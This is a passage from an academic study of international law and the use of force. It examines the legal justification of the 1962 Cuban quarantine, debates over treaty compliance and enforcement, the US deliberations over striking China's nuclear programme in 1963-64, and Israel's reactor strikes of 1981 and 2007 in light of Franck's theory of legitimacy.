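Justification mattered because the United States wanted reasons that other governments would accept but could not use against it. Most lawyers who thought the quarantine was legal preferred to justify it as self-defence. Chayes came to think that claiming self-defence when no armed attack had occurred would have made the legal case almost empty, since any government that felt threatened could make the same claim.

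The OAS was the main organisation through which the United States acted, and using it carried risks. Officials needed an extra day to contact the Latin American heads of state, and in that time the missiles might have become operational or the press might have broken the story. The vote could also have gone badly, because OAS members had several times diluted or dissented from American proposals since 1954.

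The OAS approved the quarantine unanimously on 23 October, after five or six hours. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, was addressing the Security Council when an aide handed him a telegram with the news, which he read aloud. In the WGBH interview, Chayes said the vote had an effect far beyond its legal significance because it showed that Latin American governments saw the same threat. After the vote, Chayes ran three blocks to the White House with the original resolution so that a secretary could retype the quarantine proclamation to mention it. Kennedy waited for this before signing the proclamation and authorising the navy to intercept ships. Just Security's *International Law Was Key to Solving the Cold War's Greatest Crisis* treats the episode as a model of how international organisations can serve as forums for negotiation and action.

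But Kennedy had already committed himself in public by announcing the quarantine on television the evening before the vote. He did wait for OAS approval before letting the navy stop ships. When the interviewer asked what would have happened without that approval, Chayes said the United States would have had difficulties at the UN and with European allies, whose support was already cautious. He did not say that it would have called off the quarantine.

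Robert Kennedy later wrote that the vote turned the United States from "an outlaw" into a country acting legally alongside twenty allies. But in *The National Security Lawyer, In Crisis*, Bauer (2018), who served as White House Counsel under President Obama, concludes that the policy came first and that the president then summoned lawyers to clear it. He cites Meeker's unpublished memoir, which says that Kennedy, then Attorney General, told Katzenbach as he left a meeting about the legal authority for action, "Remember now, you're working for me."

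The dates weaken his case somewhat. If the departments studied the law in August and September, the lawyers probably did not invent the OAS argument in October to support a blockade Kennedy had already chosen. But much of the evidence for the lawyers' influence comes from Chayes, who had missed the main debate and was describing his own office's work years later. In Koh's terms, the American government's conduct looks more like compliance than obedience. The government took the law seriously enough to accept a risky delay, and it expected to gain votes and allies by doing so.

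### Acheson, and the lawyers who thought the quarantine illegal

The American Society of International Law held a panel on the quarantine on 25 April 1963, where Chayes spoke along with two people who disagreed with him for opposite reasons. One was Acheson, who had wanted to bomb the missile sites. He argued that whether the quarantine was proper was not a legal question, because the Soviet Union had challenged the power, position and prestige of the United States, and law did not deal with questions of ultimate power.

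Acheson's best-known line was "The survival of nations is not a matter of law". Dean Rusk, Kennedy's Secretary of State, thought this was true as far as it went. Rusk (1976), in *Reflections on War and Peace, Collective Security, and the Snapping Hounds*, proposed adding that in a nuclear world the survival of nations may depend on law. When Acheson said that Kennedy had merely been lucky, Rusk agreed about the luck but replied that one can plan to be lucky.

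Acheson's view does not describe how leaders behaved in the crisis very well, since he himself took part in a long legal debate before Kennedy decided. It is harder to dismiss as a view of what leaders are justified in doing, and Chayes accepted some of it. In the WGBH interview, he mentioned Lincoln's breaches of the Constitution during the Civil War and said that a government might sometimes be justified in going beyond the law, although he thought it should weigh the legal issues first.

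It is also unclear whether survival was at stake in Cuba. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said the missiles did not change the military balance, and Chayes thought the danger was mostly political, because success might have encouraged Khrushchev to push further. Acheson included prestige among the things that law does not govern, but an exception that broad would cover most of what great powers have fought about.

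The other dissenter was Quincy Wright, an eminent international lawyer who thought the quarantine clearly illegal, according to Opinio Juris. The critics started from the State Department's own premise that there had been no armed attack. Stopping ships at sea was still a use of force, and Article 53 of the Charter bars regional bodies such as the OAS from taking "enforcement action" without the Security Council's authorisation, which the Soviet Union would have vetoed.

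The State Department's lawyers replied that the OAS had only recommended force, not ordered it, so the quarantine was not enforcement action. They also suggested that the Security Council had in effect authorised the quarantine by not condemning it. This second argument is weak, because the United States could have vetoed any condemnation. Chayes admitted that his theory had "soft spots".

Some observers thought the legal debate mainly concealed a difference in power. *Raymond Aron's "International Law"*, in The New Republic, presented the French sociologist's view that a realistic international law might let small countries choose their own form of government but could not give them the right to acquire missile bases. He noted that the United States was prepared to do in its own hemisphere what Britain and France had not been allowed to do at Suez in 1956.

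### What management can do about an attack

Much of the managerial model does not apply to a decision to attack. Chayes and Chayes concede this about capacity when they note that every state, however poor or badly organised, can refrain from the atmospheric nuclear tests banned by the 1963 treaty. Every state can also refrain from bombing a neighbour. A state cannot plead that it lacked the money or expertise to refrain from attacking Cuba, and it needs no transitional period to stop planning an air strike. The parts of the model that still apply are ambiguity and the need to give reasons.

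In most of the Chayeses' examples, ambiguity explains how a well-meaning government ends up in breach. In 1962 its effects were more mixed. The State Department read "armed attack" narrowly, rejecting the easiest excuse for bombing, but read the rules on regional organisations generously enough to permit a blockade. Because it was unclear what the Charter allowed, Kennedy had an option between doing nothing and attacking, and an argument for it that many lawyers could accept. We cannot know whether he would have respected a clearer prohibition.

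The need to give reasons had a more definite effect. Because the United States would have to defend its actions to other governments, its lawyers worried about the missiles in Turkey, and its diplomats spent a day consulting Latin American governments. But jawboning normally takes months or years and works on a state that is still doing what others object to, whereas a surprise attack is over before anyone can question it. Other governments had some influence over Kennedy because his lawyers advised him to get approval beforehand, when a refusal would still have mattered.

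The Chayeses accept that deliberate breaches happen, especially when circumstances have changed a great deal since the original bargain, and they do not claim that discussion would stop a government set on attacking. Koh's separate objection to their model concerns how a rule becomes part of a state's own thinking. Political scientists mainly object that the model may not explain even the compliance it was meant to explain.

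### Shallow treaties and the case for punishment

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raise the objection in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They accept that states usually comply with treaties and that punishment is rare, but they do not think this shows that punishment is unnecessary, because states choose which treaties to sign and may avoid any that would need serious enforcement.

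They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75 per cent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Both districts' orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that her own orchestras may have switched to easier music.

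The difficulty of the music corresponds to a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. The first agreement on strategic arms between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing number. The second let each side's total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Even the Montreal Protocol, one of the Chayeses' favourite examples, may have mostly written down cuts that polluters were already prepared to make.

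A small game shows why deeper treaties should need more punishment. Suppose two states sign a treaty and decide in each round whether to comply or cheat. If both comply, each gains $c$ compared with having no treaty. A state that cheats while the other complies gets a larger amount, $d$, for that round. The other then suspends the treaty for $n$ rounds, during which neither gains anything, and afterwards both go back to complying. States care somewhat less about the future than the present, so a gain in the next round is worth only a fraction $\delta$ of the same gain now. Complying is the better choice if the one-off profit from cheating is no larger than what the cheater loses during the suspension:

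$$d - c \le c(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^n)$$

The table uses invented payoffs, with $\delta$ set at 0.95.

| Treaty | Gain per round from complying ($c$) | Gain from cheating once ($d$) | Extra profit from cheating ($d - c$) | Suspension needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 rounds |
| Deeper | 3 | 21 | 18 | 8 rounds |
| Deepest | 5 | 105 | 100 | None is long enough |

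Under the shallow treaty, a cheater loses 0.95 from one round of suspension, slightly less than the 1 it gains by cheating, and a second round raises the loss to 1.85. Under the deepest treaty, a cheater loses only 95 even if the suspension is permanent, which is still less than it gains. Both states would benefit most from the deepest treaty if they kept to it, but neither could trust the other to do so.

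Downs and colleagues find a similar pattern in a more careful model of tariffs, in which each side would charge 100 per cent without a treaty. Two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5 per cent cut. Endless punishment can support a cut of at most about 37 per cent.

The result also depends heavily on patience. If $\delta$ falls to 0.5, a state gains 18 by cheating and loses only 3 if the deeper treaty is permanently suspended.

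The evidence outside the model is mixed but generally supports the critics. Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reports a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement across a set of environmental agreements. States have also plainly cheated on purpose under some ambitious treaties. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan and Italy built cruisers about 20 per cent larger than they announced, which is hard to blame on ambiguity or incapacity.

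The two sides explain the same success differently. For decades an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, with little effect, because nobody could monitor captains on the open ocean. In 1978 the members instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and nearly every owner complied. Chayes and Chayes present this as a case of choosing a rule that is easy to check. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and that detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Inspection and punishment probably worked together, since a port has to know which ships to detain.

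Downs and his co-authors find it harder to explain the arms treaties from the end of the Cold War, which made deep cuts without strong enforcement provisions. The START agreement, for example, cut nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent. They reply that the Soviet system that would have built more weapons was disappearing, so the cuts may have been less of a sacrifice than they looked. That may be right, but it is convenient for their argument, and it shows how hard it is to measure a treaty's depth. They also concede that changes in ideas, technology and prices have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

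The Chayeses anticipated part of the criticism in 1993. They noted that governments may settle for a looser agreement if they doubt that others will comply with a strict one, and thought that a loose agreement could develop into a more serious one. Downs and his colleagues doubt that it develops much without better enforcement.

The managerial model is about treaties that limit things like tariffs and pollution, but it can be extended to the ban on force. In most years, most states need little restraint to obey Article 2(4), but in October 1962 the United States needed a great deal, because it had the means to bomb the missile sites and officials who badly wanted to. The punishment Kennedy feared most was Soviet retaliation, which did not depend on the law, because Moscow would have had the same reasons to retaliate against an air strike whether or not the OAS had approved it. The penalty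 for illegality was mainly trouble with allies and at the UN, and Kennedy's advisers thought avoiding it was worth a day's delay.

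## China's nuclear programme, 1963 to 1964: a strike considered and declined

Less than three months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy was looking for a way to keep China from getting the bomb. Over the next two years American officials studied bombing raids, commando raids and a joint attack with the Soviet Union. In September 1964 President Johnson decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, and a month later China tested its first bomb.

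The military obstacles to striking China were smaller than those to striking the Soviet Union in the 1940s. If the belief that Americans do not start wars by surprise protected the Soviet Union then, its effect should be easier to detect in China's case. China had no bomb, no missiles that could reach American cities and no army within reach of Western Europe. American intelligence had identified only two plants that might produce material for a bomb, and planners assumed that aircraft could disable both without nuclear weapons.

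### Kennedy's alarm and the approach to Moscow

In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable", and that the United States should be ready to act unless the Chinese stopped trying to build nuclear weapons. Bundy later dismissed these discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used newly declassified documents to show that the planning was real and that Bundy was central to it.

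William Foster, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, remembered Kennedy thinking aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. At a White House meeting in June 1963, Foster himself said that if Washington and Moscow worked together, they could handle the Chinese, even if it took "an accidental drop on their facilities". The State Department's official history omitted that remark, according to *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), a post on Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a private research institute.

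Kennedy wanted Soviet help because China and the Soviet Union, though formally allies, were quarrelling bitterly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also thought Soviet help would make a great difference. In April 1963 they listed ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests, including propaganda, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, and a tactical nuclear strike on a single Chinese target. General Curtis LeMay, who forwarded the list, called open force "unrealistic". He expected retaliation, saw that an attack would be hard to justify internationally, and doubted that China would keep a promise made under duress. But he thought Soviet cooperation might decide whether China escalated or gave in.

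Kennedy was prepared to offer a concession in return for that cooperation. The Soviets disliked the multilateral force, a planned NATO missile fleet that would have given West Germany a say in the use of nuclear weapons, and Kennedy raised the possibility of abandoning it. Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official, drafted a plan that began with Soviet persuasion and ended with joint air strikes.

In July Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, went to Moscow to negotiate a partial test ban. Kennedy told him to explore Khrushchev's "willingness either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" against the Chinese programme. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant a military strike. Khrushchev would not discuss the proposal. He replied that the bomb would make China "more restrained", because those without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. Burr and Richelson add that he could hardly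 risk being caught plotting with Washington against another communist government.

### Bombers and commandos

The Pentagon also planned for an attack without Soviet help. On 31 July William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior defence official, asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to bomb the Chinese facilities with conventional weapons. The Chiefs finished it in December, a few weeks after Kennedy's assassination. The plan needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

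Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, visited Washington in September 1963 and proposed a commando raid, with Taiwan supplying the men and the United States the transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba by CIA-trained exiles in 1961. Even so, the two governments set up a group to study raids.

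None of these planners had established how much a Chinese bomb would matter. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, examined this in a long study finished in October 1963. He concluded that the bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia. The United States could devastate China and China could not do the same, so Chinese leaders would probably use the weapon to deter attacks on their own territory. *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) quotes him as writing that even intercontinental missiles would not remove this "basic asymmetry".

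That headline is too strong, since no president had decided to attack. But the study impressed Secretary of State Dean Rusk. Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff told McGeorge Bundy that there was less reason to strike if China was going to remain cautious.

### Robert Johnson looks for a justification

In April 1964 Robert Johnson finished a second, top-secret paper, *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, about how the United States might justify an attack. He assumed that open action "must be based upon some form of political justification" (Johnson, 1964). He ruled out a simple "power play", even a joint one with the Soviets, because it would do too much political damage. He then examined two possible grounds for an open attack and the option of acting in secret.

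The first was Chinese aggression. If China invaded a neighbour, the United States could either threaten to bomb China's nuclear plants or hit them during a wider air campaign, in an "incidental, perhaps accidental" attack. But the plants were deep in the interior, far from any likely battlefield, so the air force would have to bomb other inland targets too for the attack to look like part of a general response. American officials had also been telling Asian governments that a Chinese bomb would not matter much, so they could not easily claim that it was grave enough to justify an attack. Johnson also thought an invasion on that scale was the least likely form of Chinese military action.

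The second was disarmament. The United States could try to establish, through treaties, that no country without nuclear weapons had a right to acquire them, and then treat China as a violator. Johnson found a problem at nearly every step. France was unlikely to sign, and without France the Soviet Union would probably refuse. China might test a bomb before the negotiations ended, and other governments would then regard it, like France, as an existing nuclear power. Even if everyone agreed on economic sanctions, there would be a "very wide logical, legal and political gap" between sanctions and an attack by the United States alone. Johnson thought agreeing on sanctions would count against using force, presumably because governments would have chosen a milder penalty.

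Covert action seemed the most politically feasible option. A hundred men from Taiwan might overwhelm the guards at one plant and damage it before the Chinese killed them. But few people would believe Taiwan had acted without American approval, and China might retaliate against the island.

Johnson concluded that unless China committed major aggression, any justification for an open attack was "likely to appear very inadequate to ourselves and others". China could present the attack as a white country's attempt to keep non-white countries militarily inferior.

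### The decision of September 1964

By late summer, satellite photographs showed a test site nearly ready at Lop Nur, in western China. On 15 September Rusk, McGeorge Bundy, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and CIA director John McCone met at the State Department. They agreed that letting China test was better than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider attacking the plants if fighting with China broke out for some other reason, and they wanted to ask the Soviets again about a joint warning or a joint attack. President Johnson approved these recommendations the same day.

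Ten days later Bundy raised the subject with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Dobrynin took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance for either of their countries. Burr and Richelson think this effectively settled the matter. White House staff had told a senior CIA official "to keep his mouth shut" when he asked about acting against the plants.

On 15 October CIA scientists predicted a test within six to eight months. China tested the next day.

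### Which reasons counted most

Robert Johnson's low estimate of the danger probably mattered most, because it made every drawback of an attack harder to accept. Burr and Richelson cannot establish that President Johnson read the full studies, although Rusk put a summary in the president's evening reading. Not everyone agreed with the estimate. Bundy thought a related State Department paper "defused the issue too much". Burr (2014) reports in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960–1964 Part II* that a Pentagon office warned nine days before the test that by 1980 a serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans.

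The intelligence was as doubtful as Johnson had feared. American agencies' July 1963 estimate, *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, reported "substantial" gaps. Analysts expected China to use plutonium, which they thought the plant at Baotou was making. But fallout from the test showed that the bomb contained enriched uranium, which had come from the other known plant, at Lanzhou. Johnson had described that plant as incomplete. A raid on Baotou alone, which Kennedy had asked about, would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

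Johnson estimated that even a more successful attack would have delayed the programme by only four or five years, because China could rebuild, perhaps underground. The United States would then have faced the same decision with a lower chance of success. Retaliation was less frightening than in the Soviet case, but a Chinese attack on Taiwan would have forced Washington either to widen the war or to abandon an ally.

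Of the reasons for declining a strike, the presidential election is the hardest to weigh. Lyndon Johnson was running as the candidate of peace against Barry Goldwater, a hawkish senator, and had joked to a reporter that he couldn't let Goldwater and China get the bomb at the same time. A war with China would have ruined that campaign. He still approved the approach to Dobrynin seven weeks before the vote, though he may have expected the Soviets to refuse.

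Officials repeatedly raised the political damage that an unprovoked attack would do, from LeMay's covering memorandum to the September decision. Three days before that decision, Rusk opposed even a U-2 flight over China because losing the plane would do too much political damage, according to a note in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's documentary history. The president approved a different flight plan. The concern was real, but Lyndon Johnson had several other good reasons to refuse a strike, so the case cannot show that this concern alone would have stopped him.

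### Little sign of self-image

The word "unprovoked" recalls the 1950 objection to preventive war, but the officials who used it in September 1964 were still willing to consider a joint attack with the Soviets, which would have been just as unprovoked. They seem to have objected mainly to acting alone, which would have brought blame and a risk of Soviet intervention.

Kennedy and Paul Nitze also considered force against China after hearing or making moral arguments against surprise attack. In October 1962 Kennedy heard his brother compare an air strike on Cuba to Pearl Harbor, and within a year he was musing about using anonymous aircraft against China's nuclear programme. Nitze, whose group had called surprise attack "morally corrosive" in 1950, asked for the Joint Chiefs' study of how to coerce China in 1963. In 1965, as Secretary of the Navy, he joined other officials in proposing to sink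 a Chinese missile submarine on its first voyage.

The surviving papers do not support Silverstone's claim that a norm against preventive war had a decisive effect in these years. The target was weak and a president had called it intolerable, yet the papers contain much less moral language than those of 1950. Robert Johnson's phrase "to ourselves and others" may lend the self-image theory some support, since he expected Americans as well as foreigners to find the excuses inadequate. Officials may also have left moral objections unspoken.

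### A pretext without lawyers

Robert Johnson also barely discussed law in his paper. He used the word "legal" once, in the phrase about the gap between sanctions and force, and never mentioned the UN Charter. Walt Rostow, who directed the Policy Planning Council, sent the paper to about twenty officials. Abram Chayes, still the State Department's Legal Adviser, was not among them, although his office had spent weeks on the law before the Cuban crisis.

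Johnson also left out a legal argument that a lawyer would probably have noticed. Article 2(4) covers force between states, and the United States recognised the government on Taiwan as the government of all China, so Washington could have tried to describe a Taiwanese raid on Baotou as part of a civil war. Johnson valued Taiwan's commandos only because they might hide the American role.

Yet the grounds Johnson considered resemble the Charter's exceptions. A Chinese invasion would have allowed the United States to help defend the victim under Article 51, and the disarmament plan sought the kind of collective approval the Security Council is supposed to give. He arrived at both by asking what other governments would accept. His paper does not show whether those governments were judging by the Charter or disliked unprovoked attacks for older reasons.

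The search for a pretext is still evidence that rules mattered. Officials spent months looking for an acceptable reason to attack, which they would not have needed if they had thought a great power could bomb whatever it liked. Johnson rejected the proposed pretexts because other people would see through them. Kennedy's anonymous plane and Foster's accidental bomb suggest the same thing, since a government that expects to defend an attack in public has less need to disguise it.

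But a rule that gives way to a good pretext offers limited protection, and the Vietnam War soon provided a partial pretext. In November 1964 McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear plants would be worth attacking if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. The bombing began in 1965, but President Johnson deliberately avoided anything that might bring China into the war. His wish to avoid fighting China therefore probably restrained him more than the lack of a pretext did.

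### The Soviet threat of 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union and China were fighting on their border, and Moscow threatened China's nuclear facilities. In August 1969 a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react to an attack on the facilities. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow intended to strike. Richard Nixon, now president, thought China's nuclear potential called for a new relationship with Beijing. In September his Under Secretary of State, Elliot Richardson, said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel grew into a massive breach of international peace and security.

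Richardson's phrase came close to the Charter's language, but Washington also had a strategic reason to use it. A State Department intelligence analyst had argued in 1963 that the United States should keep the weaker communist power from having to submit to the stronger one, and that a modest Chinese nuclear force might help. The journalist Patrick Tyler has argued that Nixon seriously considered tacitly supporting a Soviet strike. If so, he was considering the same bargain Kennedy had offered Khrushchev, with the roles reversed.

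## Israel's strikes on reactors, 1981 and 2007: Franck's theory of legitimacy

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet received its fuel. The United States had decided against a similar attack on China in 1964. Israel announced the raid the next day, and the Security Council unanimously condemned it within a fortnight. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria, which it did not admit for more than ten years. That strike met so little protest that the Council never voted on it.

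Thomas Franck's theory of legitimacy explains the reaction to the 1981 strike well, but the reaction to the 2007 strike less well. Franck wrote in *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988) that "the surprising thing about international law is that nations ever obey its strictures." He thought governments obey, occasionally even against their short-term interest, partly because of qualities in the rules themselves.

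### What gives a rule its pull

Franck argued that how strongly a rule pulls states to comply depends on its legitimacy, meaning their belief that it was made and is applied by right process. In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), he set out four properties of a rule that strengthen this belief, and he returned to them in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* (1995).

Determinacy is how clear a rule's meaning is. A 1958 convention defined the continental shelf, the seabed whose resources a coastal state controls, as extending to a depth of 200 metres, or deeper wherever those resources could be exploited. Better drilling technology therefore enlarged the shelf, and Franck thought the convention had in a sense established no rule at all. A 1982 convention set the limits using distances from the coast, the thickness of sediment and the line where the water is 2,500 metres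 deep. These rules are much more complicated, but other states can use a chart to show that a government has claimed too much.

Franck's other example comes from Nicaragua's case against the United States in the 1980s. When the United States accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction, it excluded domestic matters and reserved the right to decide for itself what was domestic. Its lawyers could have ended the case by declaring that mining Nicaragua's harbours was a domestic matter. Instead they tried several weaker arguments, all of which left the decision to the judges, and lost. According to Franck, no lawyer wanted to make such a laughable claim to fifteen judges. Few governments want others to see them breaking a rule, so they prefer to reinterpret it, and a determinate rule leaves less room for reinterpretation.

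Symbolic validation means the rituals, emblems and pedigree that mark a rule or institution as part of the wider order. UN peacekeepers are often too lightly armed to defend themselves if a war resumes, but their blue helmets restrain stronger armies more than their weapons could. A rule's age has a similar effect. After Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran pointed to the embassy's past help for the Shah's brutal secret police. Neither the ICJ nor the Security Council would consider this an excuse, because diplomatic immunity is so old and so much else depends on it.

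Coherence requires a rule to treat like cases alike and to fit the principles behind other rules. Franck imagines a debt-relief scheme that would fail this test because it forgives only countries whose names begin with the letters A to M. Exceptions are acceptable if they rest on a principle. The postwar trade agreement obliged members to offer all their partners the same terms, but later let rich countries favour goods from the poorest ones. This exception served the agreement's purpose of increasing trade for everyone.

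Adherence is a rule's connection to higher rules about how rules are made, interpreted and applied. For example, a town's tax code draws its authority from the national constitution. States share no constitution, but they accept that treaties are binding. A 1969 convention restates this principle, and governments that never joined the convention still consider themselves bound by their treaties. Franck concludes that the obligation comes with membership of the community of states. An improvised bargain between two governments may hold without the backing of higher rules, but he expects it to put less pressure on them to comply.

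By 1995 Franck had made legitimacy one of two parts of a broader idea, fairness. The other part is distributive justice, which concerns who gets what. Legitimacy serves the wish for order, while justice serves the wish for change, so the two can conflict. Franck compared them to the grapes blended in a Bordeaux, because nobody can permanently settle the best proportions.

### How the ban on force measures up

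The ban on force and its self-defence exception score differently on the four properties.

| Property | Ban on force (Article 2(4)) | Self-defence exception (Article 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | High for open attacks: bombers crossing a border are plainly force | Fairly high for "armed attack", low once "imminent" attacks count |
| Symbolic validation | High: a central promise of the UN's founding treaty | High: the Charter calls the right "inherent" |
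| Coherence | High in wording, low in enforcement because of the veto | Moderate: every state has the right, but each is the first judge of its own case |
| Adherence | Very high: protection from aggression comes with statehood itself | High: it rests on the same treaty and on older custom |

The UN has largely accepted that states may defend themselves before they are attacked. In a 2005 report Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, wrote that Article 51 fully covers imminent threats. Franck quotes him in *The Power of Legitimacy and the Legitimacy of Power* (2006), and distinguishes an imminent attack from a latent danger. He finds the distinction already clear in an 1820 statement by Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, that Britain would act against actual danger but not on "abstract and speculative Principles of Precaution".

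Franck's example of the first kind is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, after Egypt had ordered out the UN force that separated the two countries, moved its own army into the buffer zone and declared the Gulf of Aqaba closed to Israeli shipping. An attack on a half-built reactor belongs to the second kind. But "imminent", the word that separates the two kinds, can be interpreted broadly. American lawyers would have been ridiculed for calling Nicaragua's harbours domestic, whereas a government can call a reactor an imminent threat and find respectable lawyers to agree. It only has to ask when the last good chance to stop the enemy will pass, rather than when the enemy will attack.

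The veto weakens coherence because it shields permanent members, and anyone they choose to protect, from the punishment that other states could face for the same attack. It does rest on a principle, since its drafters feared that enforcing the Charter against a great power would mean a world war. It also has excellent adherence, because every UN member accepted it by joining. But it is hard to reconcile with the equality of states, which Article 2(1) proclaims and Franck counts among the system's highest rules.

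### Osirak

Menachem Begin's government justified the Osirak raid as self-defence. Iraq had been formally at war with Israel since 1948, and Israeli intelligence believed the reactor would give Saddam Hussein plutonium for bombs. Begin also said that Israel had to act before Iraq loaded the fuel, because a later raid could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The raid was therefore urgent because Israel might lose its opportunity to bomb, since nobody claimed that an Iraqi nuclear attack was less than years away.

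All fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, Israel's closest ally, voted for *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)* on 19 June. The resolution quoted Article 2(4) and condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter. It also noted that Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted international inspectors at Osirak.

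Franck's theory would predict this, since the ban is clearest when one state's aircraft bomb another's territory and the government responsible says so. Franck also remarked that the Council's members usually begin a resolution by citing the Charter provisions and earlier decisions behind it to borrow their authority, which is an example of adherence.

The Council's vote was unanimous, but its fifteen members did not agree on what the self-defence exception allows. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said she considered the raid a violation only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. On that reasoning, the same raid might have been lawful after another year of failed diplomacy. The British ambassador denied that there had been any instant or overwhelming necessity, which is Webster's test from the *Caroline* affair. The penalties were also light. The Council imposed no sanctions,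 and the United States would have vetoed them. Washington delayed delivery of some fighter aircraft to Israel but released them within about three months.

The rule's pull did not stop Israel either. Begin's ministers argued for months, and Shimon Peres, the opposition leader, privately warned him that a raid would isolate the country. Peres was predicting how other governments would react, and so perhaps indirectly talking about law. Begin accepted the risk and promised afterwards that Israel would do the same to any enemy that tried to build weapons of mass destruction. Even so, he claimed a right under the Charter and did not say that survival put Israel above it.

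### The Syrian reactor

In 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert, that appeared to show a reactor of North Korean design. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush declined, and wrote in his memoirs that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies would say that it had a weapons programme. The agencies were confident that the building held a reactor, but they had not found the plant that would extract plutonium from its fuel. Four years after the invasion of Iraq, Bush had good reason to worry about evidence, regardless of his view of the UN Charter.

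Israel bombed the building on 6 September. Military censors kept Israeli newspapers from confirming it, and the government admitted responsibility only in March 2018. Syria complained to the UN that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, but denied having a reactor and soon cleared the site. In April 2008 the United States published its intelligence about the building. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, was one of the few prominent officials to object, complaining that Israel had bombed first and left the questions for later. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, which Syria should have declared.

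One explanation for the muted response to the 2007 strike is that the ban's pull had weakened since 1981. The best evidence is that the Security Council did nothing after April 2008, when foreign governments could no longer claim ignorance, or in 2018, when Israel took credit for the strike.

Another possible explanation is secrecy. In 1981 Israel claimed a legal right to strike. Governments had a reason to object, because silence would have looked like acceptance, and international custom develops partly from such claims and the responses to them. In 2007 Israel made no claim, so governments that disliked the strike could ignore it without conceding that preventive attacks are lawful, and those that privately welcomed it did not have to defend it. This explanation still holds after the American disclosure of 2008, since Israel had still not asserted a right. It works less well for 2018,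 when Israel acknowledged the raid, though by then the raid was more than ten years old and Syria was in a civil war.

Israel stayed silent mainly because Olmert's government thought that Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, could overlook a raid that nobody admitted but might have to avenge a public humiliation. This concern had little to do with law and would have been a reason for silence even without the Charter.

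Syria's own conduct probably mattered at least as much. Councils and courts usually wait for a complaint. Iraq made one to the Security Council, as a treaty member with inspectors on site. Syria could not ask the Council to condemn the attack without admitting that it had kept a reactor secret from the IAEA, and it preferred to hide the evidence.

The two strikes differ in too many ways to show that the rule's pull declined. General approval of a preventive strike that the attacker openly claimed and the victim complained about would be much better evidence. The two cases do suggest that the condemnation in 1981 depended on somebody asking for a judgement.

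Ian Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999) separates three reasons for obeying a rule. An actor may fear a stronger power's punishment (coercion), calculate that obeying serves its interests (self-interest), or believe that the rule ought to be obeyed (legitimacy), a belief that shapes what it takes its interests to be. Koh's "compliance" covers the first two, and his "obedience" is close to the third. Hurd expects a society that relies on coercion to spend heavily on surveillance and to see poor compliance whenever the enforcer isn't watching. People who think a rule legitimate should obey it even when nobody is watching. Israel broke the ban on force both openly and in secret, so its leaders evidently did not think they ought to obey the ban, as ordinarily read, when it protected reactors in hostile countries, though they may have sincerely believed in a wider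 right of self-defence.

### Is the theory circular?

Robert Keohane, a political scientist known for explaining international institutions by self-interest, called Franck's theory circular in a 1997 essay reprinted in *Power and Governance in a Partially Globalized World* (2002). Franck uses legitimacy to explain why states comply with rules, but if their compliance is also the evidence that they find a rule legitimate, the explanation is empty.

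Some of Franck's own passages leave him open to the charge. He writes that the only evidence for the highest rules of the international system is that "states habitually act in accordance with them" and that courts apply them. Similarly, he infers that the word "domestic" was determinate from the fact that American lawyers did not stretch it.

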